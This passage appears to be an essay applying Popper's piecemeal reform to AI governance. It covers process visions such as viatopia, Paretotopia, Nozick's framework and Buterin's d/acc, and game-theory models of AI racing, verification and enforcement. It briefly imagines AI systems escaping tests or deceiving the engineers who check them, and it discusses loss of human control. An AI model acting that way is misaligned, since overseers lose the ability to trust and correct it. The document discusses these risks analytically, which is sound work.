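Popper's advice to fight concrete evils fits some of AI's dangers much better than others. A worker who has lost a job to AI can describe the loss. Nobody has lived through a permanent loss of human control, so no victims can testify to it, and people who doubt it will happen have no sufferers to compare themselves with. People know this feared catastrophe, like an ideal society, only through imagination and argument.

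Popper also considered future catastrophes. *Utopia and Violence* opens with a warning that new weapons might destroy civilisation in the first decade after the war, and in a later note he said he would change only "first" to "second". But his listeners knew what atomic bombs had done to two cities. People who worry about AI can look for smaller harms of the kind they fear, such as a system that escapes from a test or deceives the engineers checking it. Such incidents would give a reformer something concrete to start from, although people could still disagree about whether they foreshadow anything worse.

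Popper's method of trial and error is also difficult to apply to advanced AI, because it depends on mistakes that people can survive and correct. He prefers small experiments partly because a grave failure could destroy the will to reform. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, they might get no second attempt. His method therefore gives them a strong reason to avoid irreversible experiments, but no way to identify in advance which experiments are irreversible. For that, they need theories, tests on weaker systems and detailed scenarios of how things could go wrong. They have to think carefully about a future that nobody has experienced, though they don't need a picture of utopia.

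### Whether reformers need an ideal to steer by

Philosophers distinguish *ideal theory*, which describes a perfectly just society, from *nonideal theory*, which asks what to do in an unjust one. *Principles and Policies* (2016) suggests that Popper's piecemeal engineering fits well into nonideal theory as a way to put policies into practice. The remaining dispute is whether reformers also need an ideal to guide them.

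The economist Amartya Sen argues in his 2009 book *The Idea of Justice* that people can judge which of two societies is better without first describing a perfect one. Similarly, they can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing that Everest is the highest. They can also judge that the world would be safer if companies tested AI systems before release.

The philosopher A. John Simmons replies that a reform chosen in this way can improve matters now but block the route to something much better, and that reformers will not notice this if they have no idea what they are ultimately aiming for.

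In an invented example, a country is considering a limit on how fast its companies may develop AI and an inspection treaty with a rival. Its government rates the present situation at 5. It rates the limit alone at 3, because the rival could overtake the country, and the treaty alone at 4, because inspections would expose secrets without slowing anybody down. It rates the two together at 9, because both countries would slow down and each could check on the other. If the government considers one reform at a time and accepts only improvements, it will reject both and stay at 5.

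The government can still find the best choice here with Sen's method if it ranks all four combinations. It only has to think of putting the two reforms together, which doesn't require a picture of an ideal society. Simmons has a better case when reaching the goal takes dozens of reforms over many years, because nobody could list and rank every combination. Reformers could then use a rough idea of the goal to decide which combinations to examine.

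Alexander's criticism of Popper centres on this kind of example. He shares Popper's doubts about planning a whole society. He thinks a utopian plan can succeed only with a skilled and benevolent leader, successors who stick to the plan, and enough knowledge of what society will need. He regards the lack of knowledge as the main obstacle, since societies without utopian plans also have to worry about their leaders. But Popper argues that people cannot have this knowledge because they lack experience, which leaves open the possibility that they could gain it by trying. Alexander thinks repeated failures, above all the Soviet one, are better evidence that people cannot have this knowledge.

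Alexander's main complaint is that Popper considers only two options, repairing one institution or rebuilding everything. He proposes *multifaceted social engineering*, in which a government changes a set of connected policies together. He borrows an image that the biologist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Each possible combination of policies is a point on a landscape, and its height stands for how well society does under it. Walkers who only go uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a far higher one across the valley. To reach the higher hill they have to go downhill first, which means accepting that society may do worse for a while.

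In his 2016 book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, the philosopher Gerald Gaus uses a similar landscape metaphor but reaches a more cautious conclusion. He argues that people understand societies like their own fairly well but very different ones poorly. If they pursue a very different society that seems ideal, they may give up a sure improvement to their own and then find that the ideal is worse than it looked.

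The same invented country can illustrate his point. Suppose it could pass a simple testing law that was certain to bring it to 7, but would have to give up that law to get both the limit and the treaty. If the combined reforms have an even chance of being worth 9 or only 2, their expected value is 5.5, so the testing law is the better choice. If the chance of 9 is 90%, their expected value is 8.3, and the government should choose them instead. The decision depends on how much the government knows about the combined reforms. A hopeful essay that makes the best outcome look more attractive, but adds no evidence about how to reach it, could therefore lead the government to choose badly.

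Alexander offers two cases of multifaceted engineering, Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after the Second World War. He says that both leaders had a vision of the society they wanted but did not plan every detail, and that the crises they faced had made the public willing to accept sweeping change. These are good examples of a positive vision accompanying successful reform, but they are weaker as evidence against Popper, whose list of suitable piecemeal projects includes health insurance, unemployment insurance and budgets to prevent depressions. Much of what Roosevelt and Attlee did was of this kind, and voters could remove either leader if the reforms went wrong. The Conservatives who defeated Attlee in 1951 kept his National Health Service and returned most of the steel industry to private owners.

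## Visions that describe a process instead of an end state

Some writers share Popper's distrust of blueprints but still think people need a common direction. They describe conditions in which people could find a good future, or rules for living together while they disagree about it. If these give enough direction, rival companies and governments could act together without agreeing on an end state.

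In 2026 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, reviewed published visions of life after AGI. The review separates visions that name a destination (end-state visions) from visions that name a "generator", meaning conditions that tend to produce good outcomes (process visions). An example of a destination is a bargain with superintelligent AI in which humanity keeps a limited part of the universe and gives up the rest, while an example of a generator is a world of many communities that people are free to leave.

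A destination vision succeeds only if people reach the future it describes, whereas a generator vision succeeds as long as people can still change course, even if they end up in a future its author would not recognise. Supporters of a destination vision may therefore be willing to close off other options on the way. The survey takes nearly all its visions from AI safety, effective altruism and analytic philosophy, and its author admits to leaving out religious and non-Western thought, so it represents one community's ideas.

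### Viatopia

MacAskill told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he suggests aiming for something easier to describe, a halfway stage he calls viatopia, at which society is "on track for a near-best future" even if nobody yet knows what that future contains. He compares humanity to lost travellers who do not know where they should end up but can see that they should climb to higher ground and look around.

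MacAskill describes this higher ground using an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that the equivalents for a whole society are material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds that it would help a society steer if people kept a wide variety of futures possible, reflected on their values, and organised their debates so that better arguments win over time.

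MacAskill thinks Popper's method of fixing one urgent problem after another will not be enough, because superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once and people will have to decide which matter most. He gives the example of choosing whether to speed up AI so that it cures disease and creates abundance sooner, or to slow it down and invest in wisdom and security.

That example is also a problem for viatopia, because MacAskill lists both abundance and a low risk of catastrophe without saying how much of one to give up for the other. People who want to race for cures and people who want a pause could both say they were heading for viatopia. The aim of keeping options open favours the pause, since a society can recover from a late cure but not from extinction. However, patients who die in the meantime lose all their options. MacAskill calls the list provisional and promises to describe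 viatopia more concretely in later essays.

One version of viatopia is the "long reflection", which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted. Humanity would first make itself safe from calamity and then take its time to work out what a good life is. The Forum survey points out that this plan is circular. To become that safe, humanity would probably have to make decisions about world government, space settlement and the use of AI, some of them irreversible, before the reflection that was supposed to inform them. It is also unclear who would declare the reflection finished.

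### Paretotopia

The engineer Eric Drexler (2024) argues in *Paretotopian goal alignment* that the prospect of enormous growth could make self-interested rivals prefer sharing to fighting. The name comes from the term "Pareto improvement", a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A Paretotopian outcome is a reachable future that leaves almost everyone much better off than today.

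Suppose two countries have 50 units of resources each. Each country's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its resources, by one point for each tenfold increase. The table shows one country's change in satisfaction from today.

| Total resources | It gets half | It takes 90% | It is left with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no growth) | 0 | +0.26 | −0.70 |
| 150 (50% growth) | +0.18 | +0.43 | −0.52 |
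| 100,000 (thousandfold growth) | +3.00 | +3.26 | +2.30 |

Without growth, one country can gain only at the other's expense. With 50% growth, both can gain, but a country that takes 90% of the total gains more than twice as much as it would from an equal share and leaves the other worse off than before. After thousandfold growth, an equal share is worth 3 points, taking 90% adds only about a quarter of a point, and the country left with 10% is still 200 times richer than it was.

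Drexler concludes that grabbing is a bad bet once a country allows for the risk of conflict. For example, suppose a country that tries to take 90% and fails is left with its original 50 units, because the war has destroyed all the growth. The attempt is then worth making if its chance of success is above 41% with 50% growth, or above 92% with thousandfold growth.

The calculation depends on the assumption that a country that tries to take 90% and fails loses the growth itself. Taking 90% is worth 0.26 more than taking half in every row of the table, so the logarithm alone does not make greed less rewarding. If a country that fails is instead left with 10%, the attempt is worth making whenever its chance of success is above 73%, however large the growth.

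In a note to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler points out that on a logarithmic scale, going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 counts the same as going from $100 million to $200 million. Yet most people on $100,000 would much prefer the first. He takes this to mean that people judge future gains from where they stand now, and so would care less about doubling an enormous windfall than a logarithmic scale implies. That is plausible for personal spending, but it may not hold for a government that could double its weapons or a company that could double its chips.

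The result also fails for a party whose satisfaction rises in proportion to its resources. After thousandfold growth, half is 50,000 units and 90% is 90,000, so the larger share is still worth 80% more to that party. Even if it would lose all the growth by failing, it would try to take 90% if its chance of success were above about 56%. A company that wants as much computing power as it can get, or a movement that wants to spread its values as far as possible, might think this way.

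Growth does even less for a party that cares about status. If a country values only its share of the total, half of 100,000 units is worth no more to it than half of 100. Drexler accepts that status limits his argument, but says growth can soften the effect because everyone can have a high standard of living even when wealth is very unequal. In a 2018 talk, he imagined a world where billionaires build starships and the global poor have only orbital spacecraft. He regards the desire for power over other people as a harder problem, and his arithmetic does not solve it. This is also the motive that rival governments are most likely to suspect in each other.

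Drexler hopes that people will work out agreements in advance. In 2018, serious policymakers would not discuss thousandfold growth, so he recommended starting with milder assumptions such as very cheap solar power. Unofficial talks between countries could then produce draft agreements acceptable to groups including the American military and the Chinese Communist Party. Once AI had discredited business as usual, governments would have a plan ready, and its merit would be common knowledge in the strict sense, with "everyone knowing that everyone else knows" that the plan was good.

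### Nozick's framework for utopia

The philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is best known for defending a minimal state, which does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud and enforce contracts. In the last part of the book, he argues that such a state is also the best framework for utopia. He lists dozens of very different people, including Buddha, Elizabeth Taylor, Henry Ford and Picasso. He thinks no single kind of life could be best for all of them, and concludes that a utopia has to contain many communities, each with its own way of life.

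Nozick reaches this through a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like and live in it, but everyone in your world can leave and create their own. If you create a world where the others serve you, they will soon imagine a better one and leave, and you will be alone. A world lasts only if none of its members can imagine another lasting world that they would prefer. People who contribute something can expect to be treated well, because people in other worlds would be glad to have them.

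Real people can't create worlds by imagining them, so they have to found, join and leave communities instead. The communities do not have to be liberal. A religious village could ban alcohol, and a commune could abolish private property, because its members chose to live there and can leave. Nozick expects the communities to work as a filter, with people trying out many patterns of life, abandoning the ones they dislike and copying the ones that work. This is useful when nobody knows enough to design the best society directly.

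He also distinguishes three kinds of utopian. An imperialistic utopian wants to force everyone into one pattern, a missionary utopian wants to persuade everyone to adopt it, and an existential utopian only wants it to exist somewhere for those who choose it. The framework excludes only imperialistic utopians. The head of an AI company who publishes a vision is free to try to persuade others, but would become an imperialistic utopian by building a system that left everyone else no choice.

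### Buterin's defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed the d/acc approach that one of Foresight's two pathways follows. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) recommends speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, and choosing ones that do not require everybody to trust a central authority. He thinks the two aims belong together because, where attack is easy, people live in constant danger until somebody offers to protect them and then stays in charge.

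Buterin explains the programme by removing one part at a time:

- **Without defence**, people spread powerful technology widely and remain exposed to anyone who misuses it.
- **Without decentralisation**, they rely on a centre that may itself be the danger. He cites the World Health Organization, which for years did not acknowledge that COVID-19 was airborne.
- **Without acceleration**, they give up the benefits of growth, and whoever secretly breaks the rules gets ahead.

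His main example is a pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, pocket devices detect the virus after a software update, and any modern hospital can soon make the vaccine from public instructions. About 60% of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay home when they test positive. This is enough to end the outbreak within two months without a lockdown order.

Critics in AI safety told Buterin that he was assuming decades of preparation, when AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. He found this the most compelling objection to his programme and answered it with two kinds of regulation. The first is legal liability for those who use, offer or develop AI that causes harm. He would consider extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over. This would give a laboratory a financial reason to secure its machines before an attack,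 but it would also make some victims of hacking pay for the damage.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Each industrial AI chip would stop working unless it received three signatures every week from three major international bodies. The signatures would apply to every chip or none, so governments would struggle to exempt their own armed forces. He prefers this to a plan in which the United States races ahead and then forces limits on China. He regards both liability and the cut in computing power as stopgaps, since work that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

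He also concedes that safety is not enough and people need a positive vision of what to do with it. His own vision includes an "eventual endgame" in which superintelligence is a close combination of humans and machines. This is an end state, and many people who would welcome cleaner air would not want to merge with a computer. They can still support the defensive technologies, as long as these do not commit them to the endgame.

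### Whether a process escapes Popper's objections

Nozick's communities and Buterin's technologies come closest to Popper's limited, reversible reforms. A city that installs air filters can measure infections and remove the filters if they don't help. A failed commune harms mainly its own members, and others can learn from it. Neither proposal requires everyone to hold the same ideal, so nobody has to suppress the alternatives.

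Viatopia only partly answers Popper's objections. MacAskill avoids a final ideal, but he wants viatopia's structures to be stable enough that people cannot easily overturn them, which would also make them hard to correct if they turned out to be harmful. The Forum survey describes the problem more generally, noting that people may need a permanent rule to stop anyone from making permanent rules. It suggests treating the framework like a constitution, which people can amend only with broad agreement. This seems the best available compromise, although AI that enforced a constitution perfectly might leave later generations much less room to change it than people have with today's constitutions.

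Drexler's proposal carries a different risk. A country that follows it gives up some of its current advantage because of a forecast. If the thousandfold growth doesn't come, the country will be weaker than if it had ignored the advice. Agreements that take effect only once the growth has begun would reduce that risk, and Drexler's idea of preparing drafts for later use would allow for such agreements.

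These frameworks also favour some ways of life over others. The right to leave matters most to people who already value individual choice. A government that treats emigration as betrayal, or a believer who thinks leaving the faith leads to damnation, would reject Nozick's rules for the same reasons they would reject a liberal utopia. They might still support defences against disease, so a process vision can include more people the more it resembles a list of protections.

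### Who would enforce it

People can use a right to leave only if somebody stops their community from forcing them to stay. Nozick gives this job to a central authority, which would also settle disputes between communities and prevent them from invading one another. He says he has nothing special to add to the standard literature on keeping such an authority under control. He also admits that a community might keep its members ignorant of the alternatives, and that children need some way to learn about them.

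Everyone has to live under the central authority, including people who dislike it, so there is at least one institution that nobody can leave. Liberal states have always had this problem. According to the survey, advanced AI makes it worse because the enforcer would have to restrain parties far more capable than others. An authority able to overrule the owner of the world's most capable AI system would be very dangerous in the wrong hands, and a weaker one could not protect anybody. Buterin's three signatures divide the power to keep AI running among three bodies, any one of which could stop every industrial chip by refusing to sign.

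A community might also disappear without anyone breaking the rules. A village that bans AI might grow a tenth as much food per worker as its neighbours. Its young people could leave for better pay and its neighbours could buy up the land, until after thirty years the village is gone. Everyone would have acted freely, but people who wanted that life would have nowhere to live it. The survey also raises the possibility of digital minds whose makers designed them never to want to leave, however badly their lives are going. To prevent this, the central authority would need the power to decide what kinds of mind people may create.

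### Whether a procedure can inspire anyone

Nozick worried that nobody would fight for a minimal state, so he presented it as a framework for utopia. Supporters of a process vision of AI have the same difficulty. Keeping our options open is sensible, but few people would accept slower growth or lower pay for it.

Mass movements have formed around procedural demands before. The Chartists, a working-class movement in nineteenth-century Britain, had six demands, all about how people elected Parliament, including votes for all men and a secret ballot. More than three million people signed their petition in 1842. Many of them were hungry, though, and wanted these reforms because they hoped a reformed Parliament would do something about wages and the price of bread.

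Buterin and Drexler also rely on concrete scenes. Buterin's readers can picture a device that beeps when the air is dangerous more easily than a shift in the balance between attack and defence. But some pictures of abundance put people off. In *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) says that many people feel uneasy when technologists talk excitedly about AI doing everything and everyone being unemployed. A promise that people will keep control over their own lives may appeal to them more, even though it is less specific about what those lives will contain.

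For coordination, a dry procedure may have an advantage over a vision of abundance. A company can check whether its rival has admitted inspectors or accepted chips that need a signature, but not whether the rival sincerely hopes for abundance.

### The missing transition

The Forum survey's most important criticism is that most visions, including process visions, leave out the transition. They describe a stable arrangement but not how people would get there from a world where AI is improving quickly, institutions for cooperation are incomplete, and nobody yet knows who will hold power. The survey's author thinks the worst outcomes are concentrated in this period and asks what would prevent a "last scramble" for position before abundance arrives.

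Drexler's arithmetic shows why a scramble could happen even if everyone would be satisfied with a modest share. His result holds only if the parties treat the whole thousandfold growth as one decision. If the growth instead comes as ten doublings, and each country looks only one doubling ahead, trying to take 90% is worthwhile at each step if the chance of success is above 54%, rather than the 92% required when the growth is a single decision. A country may also fear that a rival with a lead will leave it with nothing, rather than the 10% that would make it 200 times richer, and it would then fight for safety rather than from greed. Drexler says that one side's resources need not threaten the other's security, but his article doesn't include the detailed argument for this.

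Others have noticed the same gap. One participant's *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* reports that nobody has yet proposed an especially plausible way for people's interests to survive AGI. The writer thinks the best plan so far is basically to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". In the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, challenged Buterin to write his own version, with one page on the defensive work people could begin now and another on where Buterin's future diverges from the scenario.

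In July 2026 Kokotajlo and five co-authors published a positive scenario. Tremlett (2026), in *AI 2040*, introduces it as a best guess at how humanity should handle the creation of superintelligence, so its main subject is the transition. Buterin's plan to cut computing power also partly addresses the transition, since it would give people one or two more years at the most dangerous point. But governments would have to agree to put the signing mechanism into the chips years beforehand, while still competing to buy them.

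The survey recommends starting with tools that would help under nearly all of the visions, such as better ways to forecast, negotiate and check that others are keeping an agreement. People who hope for Nozick's communities or for a long reflection could all fund these tools now. Whether rivals would use them depends on whether they want an agreement.

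## Do rivals lack a shared picture, or do their interests conflict?

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when a shared vision could change what two racing AI companies do. The companies may face a coordination problem, in which a shared picture could give them the trust they lack, or a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain by racing even if it trusted the other not to.

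### When a vision changes the choice

Suppose two developers each choose whether to be careful or to race, without knowing what the other will do. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2. A developer that is careful while its rival races gets 0. These invented numbers stand for everything a developer wants, including profit, reputation and not causing a disaster. The remaining payoff, for racing against a careful rival, determines what kind of problem they have.

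If a lone racer gets 3, the developers lack only trust. Let *p* be the probability that a developer gives to its rival being careful. Being careful is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. A developer does better by being careful when 4*p* is more than 2 + *p*, which means that *p* is more than 2/3. A developer that thinks there is a 60% chance its rival will be careful will race, and one that thinks the chance is 70% will be careful. Game theorists call this kind of coordination problem a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A shared picture could end the race by raising each developer's estimate from 60% to 70%, even if it did not increase anyone's desire for the future it describes.

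If a lone racer gets 5, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. This is always more than the 4*p* from taking care, because *p* cannot be greater than 1. Even a developer that is certain its rival will take care gets 5 by racing and 4 by taking care too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and changing the developers' expectations doesn't solve it.

If a vision raises the payoff of joint care from 4 to 6, care has an expected payoff of 6*p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival also takes care. Care is then again at least as good as racing when *p* is at least 2/3. But if the same vision also raises a lone racer's payoff from 5 to 8, racing has an expected payoff of 2 + 6*p*, and it yields 2 more than care whatever the rival does.

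| Situation | Both careful | Racing alone | Value of care | Value of racing | When care pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers lack only trust | 4 | 3 | 4*p* | 2 + *p* | *p* is at least 2/3 |
| Racing alone is tempting | 4 | 5 | 4*p* | 2 + 3*p* | Never |
| A vision improves joint success | 6 | 5 | 6*p* | 2 + 3*p* | *p* is at least 2/3 |
| It also improves winning alone | 6 | 8 | 6*p* | 2 + 6*p* | Never |

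Askell and colleagues give a general rule that covers all four rows. A developer's payoff is *a* if both developers are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only it races and *d* if both race. If *p* is the probability that its rival is careful, the developer does better on average by being careful when *p*(*a* − *c*) is greater than (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*). The left side is what it gains from care if its rival is careful too, and the right side is what it loses if its rival races, each weighted by its probability. Their five conditions for cooperation amount to higher values of *p*, *a* and *b* and lower values of *c* and *d*.

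A hopeful vision mainly affects *a* and *p*, while a warning can change *c* and *d*. Suppose new evidence of danger cuts the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 3 and the payoff from joint racing from 2 to 1. Care is then the better choice if *p* is above 1/2, even though nobody's picture of success has become more attractive. So rivals can come to want the same thing without a positive vision, which counts against the strong claim that they need one.

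### When rivals prefer different visions

Rivals may also both want an agreement but prefer different terms. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in such dilemmas, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, adopting safe practices to the stag hunt, and setting standards to the battle of the sexes. In that last game, each side prefers its own proposal but would rather accept the other's than have no agreement.

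Suppose two countries, North and South, each back vision A or vision B. If both back A, North gets 5 and South gets 3. If both back B, North gets 3 and South gets 5. If they back different visions, both get 0. Agreement on either vision is an equilibrium, meaning that neither country could do better by changing its choice alone. But neither country can tell from the payoffs which agreement to expect.

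The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each country chooses at random, with probabilities that make the other indifferent between A and B. Let *s* be the probability that South backs A. North gets 5*s* on average by backing A and 3(1 − *s*) by backing B, which are equal when *s* is 3/8. Let *n* be the probability that North backs A. South gets 3*n* on average by backing A and 5(1 − *n*) by backing B, which are equal when *n* is 5/8. Both back A with probability 5/8 × 3/8, or 15/64, and both back B with probability 3/8 × 5/8, also 15/64, so they agree only about 47% of the time.

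Each country gets an average of 15/8, or about 1.9, less than the 3 it would get by accepting its rival's vision outright. The countries share an interest in agreeing, and each has a positive vision, but they fail to agree more often than not. Publishing a third vision would not help unless it stood out from the other two.

Thomas Schelling reported a small test of a version of this game in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two players had to choose heads or tails without talking. If both chose heads, one got $3 and the other $2, and if both chose tails, the amounts were reversed. Of the 22 people who would gain more from heads, 16 chose it, as did 15 of the 22 who would gain less. Random pairs with one person from each group would have agreed about 58% of the time, compared with 48% in the mixed equilibrium. Heads was a focal point, perhaps only because people usually say it first, and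 most of the people it disadvantaged chose it anyway.

For AI, this suggests that a simple proposal can succeed even if it slightly favours one side. But Schelling's players lost nothing by accepting $2 instead of $3, since they would usually have got nothing otherwise. A government may refuse a vision that lets its rival set the terms for decades, because it expects those terms to get worse. A focal point also helps only people who want to settle on the same outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma, two developers may both see that the obvious agreement is for both to be careful, but each will still do better by breaking it.

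### What models of AI racing add

Armstrong and colleagues provide the best formal support for a shared picture, with a model that includes enmity between teams. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, so a team can get ahead by being less careful. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity also ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

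If no team knows any team's ability, including its own, each team's safety level in equilibrium is the maximum possible ability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. With a maximum ability of 1, two teams with the greatest enmity choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If their enmity falls by half, they choose complete safety. With five teams, the same fall in enmity reduces the chance of disaster only from 80% to 60%.

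Armstrong and colleagues list "agreeing to common aims" among the ways to reduce enmity. A company that would be content with the future its rival wants has less reason to take risks to beat that rival. This is a better argument for shared pictures than the promise of a larger prize, because a shared picture reduces what a company loses by coming second. The same reasoning suggests that some visions do harm. A leader who describes a rival's victory as a catastrophe increases enmity, and so does a plan to isolate hostile states, such as Amodei's entente strategy.

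Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each company continually chooses how fast to develop its AI, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Under the slower equilibrium policy, which they call pacing, a company that gets ahead of its rival may wait for it to catch up, after which both advance no faster than safety research.

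When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, and when it is high, pacing is an equilibrium but both companies racing is not. For risks in between, either can be an equilibrium. Two companies that start level would earn more by pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one example, a leader whose rival always races earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing at once, and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep both racing. A shared picture could help here if it convinced each company that the other would respond to restraint with restraint.

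A vision that makes AI seem more profitable could move the companies out of this middle range. Suppose safety research advances half as fast as a racing company, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Pacing is then possible only if the rate of disaster is at least half the difference between how quickly a company's profit grows with its own progress and how quickly it shrinks with its rival's. If these are 2 and 1, the rate of disaster has to be at least 0.5, and a rate of 0.9 is enough. If a vision persuades both companies that the first number is 3, the rate has to be at least 1. A rate of 0.9 is then too low for pacing, and the companies race.

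Fudenberg and Koh also find that patience favours pacing if the risk grows as AI gets further ahead of safety. A vision that made investors care more about distant profits could therefore help even if it described no new benefits. But both companies in the model know exactly how far safety research has come and how dangerous it is to get ahead of it. Real companies disagree about this, and one that thinks the risk is low will see no reason to pace, even if it likes its rival's picture of the future.

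Some writers doubt that states face a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for joint racing and 0 for holding back alone. They cut the payoff for joint racing to 1 because of risks such as war and loss of control. They cut the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a rival could steal the winner's model or attack its data centres, and because a narrow lead may not bring military dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

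On these numbers, that is true only in a strict sense. A state does as well by racing as by restraint if its rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival should still race. Their better argument is that a state's choice affects what its rival does. If the rival is certain to race when the state races, but has a 50% chance of holding back when the state holds back, restraint is worth 1.5 on average and racing only 1. This works only if the rival sees the restraint and believes it will last.

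A behavioural experiment suggests that companies in second place may be hard to reassure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played two companies that repeatedly chose safe or unsafe development. The game lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses it. Unsafe development always earns more in a given round, but the more often a company chooses it, the more likely that company is to lose all its earnings at the end.

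In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, a game about companies in a race, participants acted less safely when they fell behind. The researchers had also planned in advance to compare different levels of risk, but the data did not support the difference they expected. This is some evidence that a player's position in a race can matter more than how dangerous the race is. The result may not carry over to loss of control over AI, since a disaster in the game ruins only the company that took the risks. Still, it suggests that a vision of shared success should offer something to the companies that are losing.

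### How talk of a race can start one

Pessimistic expectations can spread the way hopeful ones do. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the dangers of describing AI as a race from those of an actual race, and look for descriptions that would encourage collaboration instead.

The stag hunt shows how talk of a race could cause one. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is 75% likely to be careful. Its expected payoff is 3 from care and 2.75 from racing, so it chooses care. After a year of speeches about a race, it lowers its estimate to 60%. The expected payoffs are now 2.4 from care and 2.6 from racing, so it races, although only its expectations have changed. Its rival sees this and races too, which makes the speeches appear to have been right.

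Some of those people benefit from the belief. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promote the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that OpenAI opposed restrictions on its use of copyrighted material by arguing that they would hurt America's chances against China. They also cite 2025 research by Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither China's public statements nor its known investments supported the view that it was racing to AGI. China's plans may have changed since then, and a government can hide its plans.

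Askell and colleagues see a similar danger in how economists describe companies. They themselves assume that companies care only about profit, because this is a useful worst case, but they warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. Employees who hear that every rival cares only about money may see no point in asking their own company to hold back.

But a reassuring vision can leave a developer worse off if it overstates how likely a rival is to be careful. Suppose the real chance is 50%, and a shared picture persuades the developer that it is 80%. The developer chooses care and gets 2 on average, when it could have got 2.5 by racing. Once it discovers this, it will be harder to persuade again. A vision can safely raise trust only if the rival has become more trustworthy, or if both sides change their expectations together.

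### What verification and enforcement can do

Checking what a rival is doing (verification) improves trust more reliably than a vision does, because a developer no longer has to infer its rival's conduct from its stated hopes. Enforcement changes developers' incentives by penalizing those who break an agreement.

The prisoner's dilemma in which a lone racer gets 5 changes if racing carries a fine of 4. If inspectors catch three racers in four, the fine costs a racer 3 on average. Racing alone is then worth 2, less than the 4 from joint care, and joint racing is worth −1, less than the 0 from being careful alone, so care is the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only one racer in four, the average cost is 1. Racing alone is then worth 4, the same as joint care, and joint racing is worth 1, more than being careful alone. Any doubt that the rival will be careful is then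 enough to make a developer race, so the fine achieves little without good inspection.

Companies can sometimes enforce an agreement themselves if they interact repeatedly. Suppose each is careful until it discovers that the other has raced, and then races for good. Let *q* be the chance that another round follows. Staying careful is worth 4/(1 − *q*), and breaking the agreement is worth 5 + 2*q*/(1 − *q*) if the rival finds out after one round. Staying careful is therefore at least as good if *q* is at least 1/3. If the rival takes five rounds to find out, *q* has to be at least about 80%, because the company that broke the agreement gets 5 in each of those rounds.

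Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result when companies can hide their newest systems until release. For some levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay before release is short enough, because a long delay lets a company build a lasting lead in secret. They suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased systems.

Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. With two teams at the greatest enmity and a maximum ability of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when everyone knows everyone's ability, because a leader with a close rival takes more risks to stay ahead. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, so they can't use what they learn to punish each other later. In practice, evaluators could reduce this danger by confirming that a company is keeping to an agreed limit without revealing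 how close it is to a breakthrough.

Even perfect inspection does not guarantee restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that two companies can remain stuck in a race however short the inspection delay, because racing is a sensible response to a rival that races. Inspection makes pacing possible, but each company must also expect it of the other. A shared picture may be most useful here, as a focal point for choosing between racing and pacing, either of which would sustain itself. A plain agreement on a date and a speed limit might work equally well.

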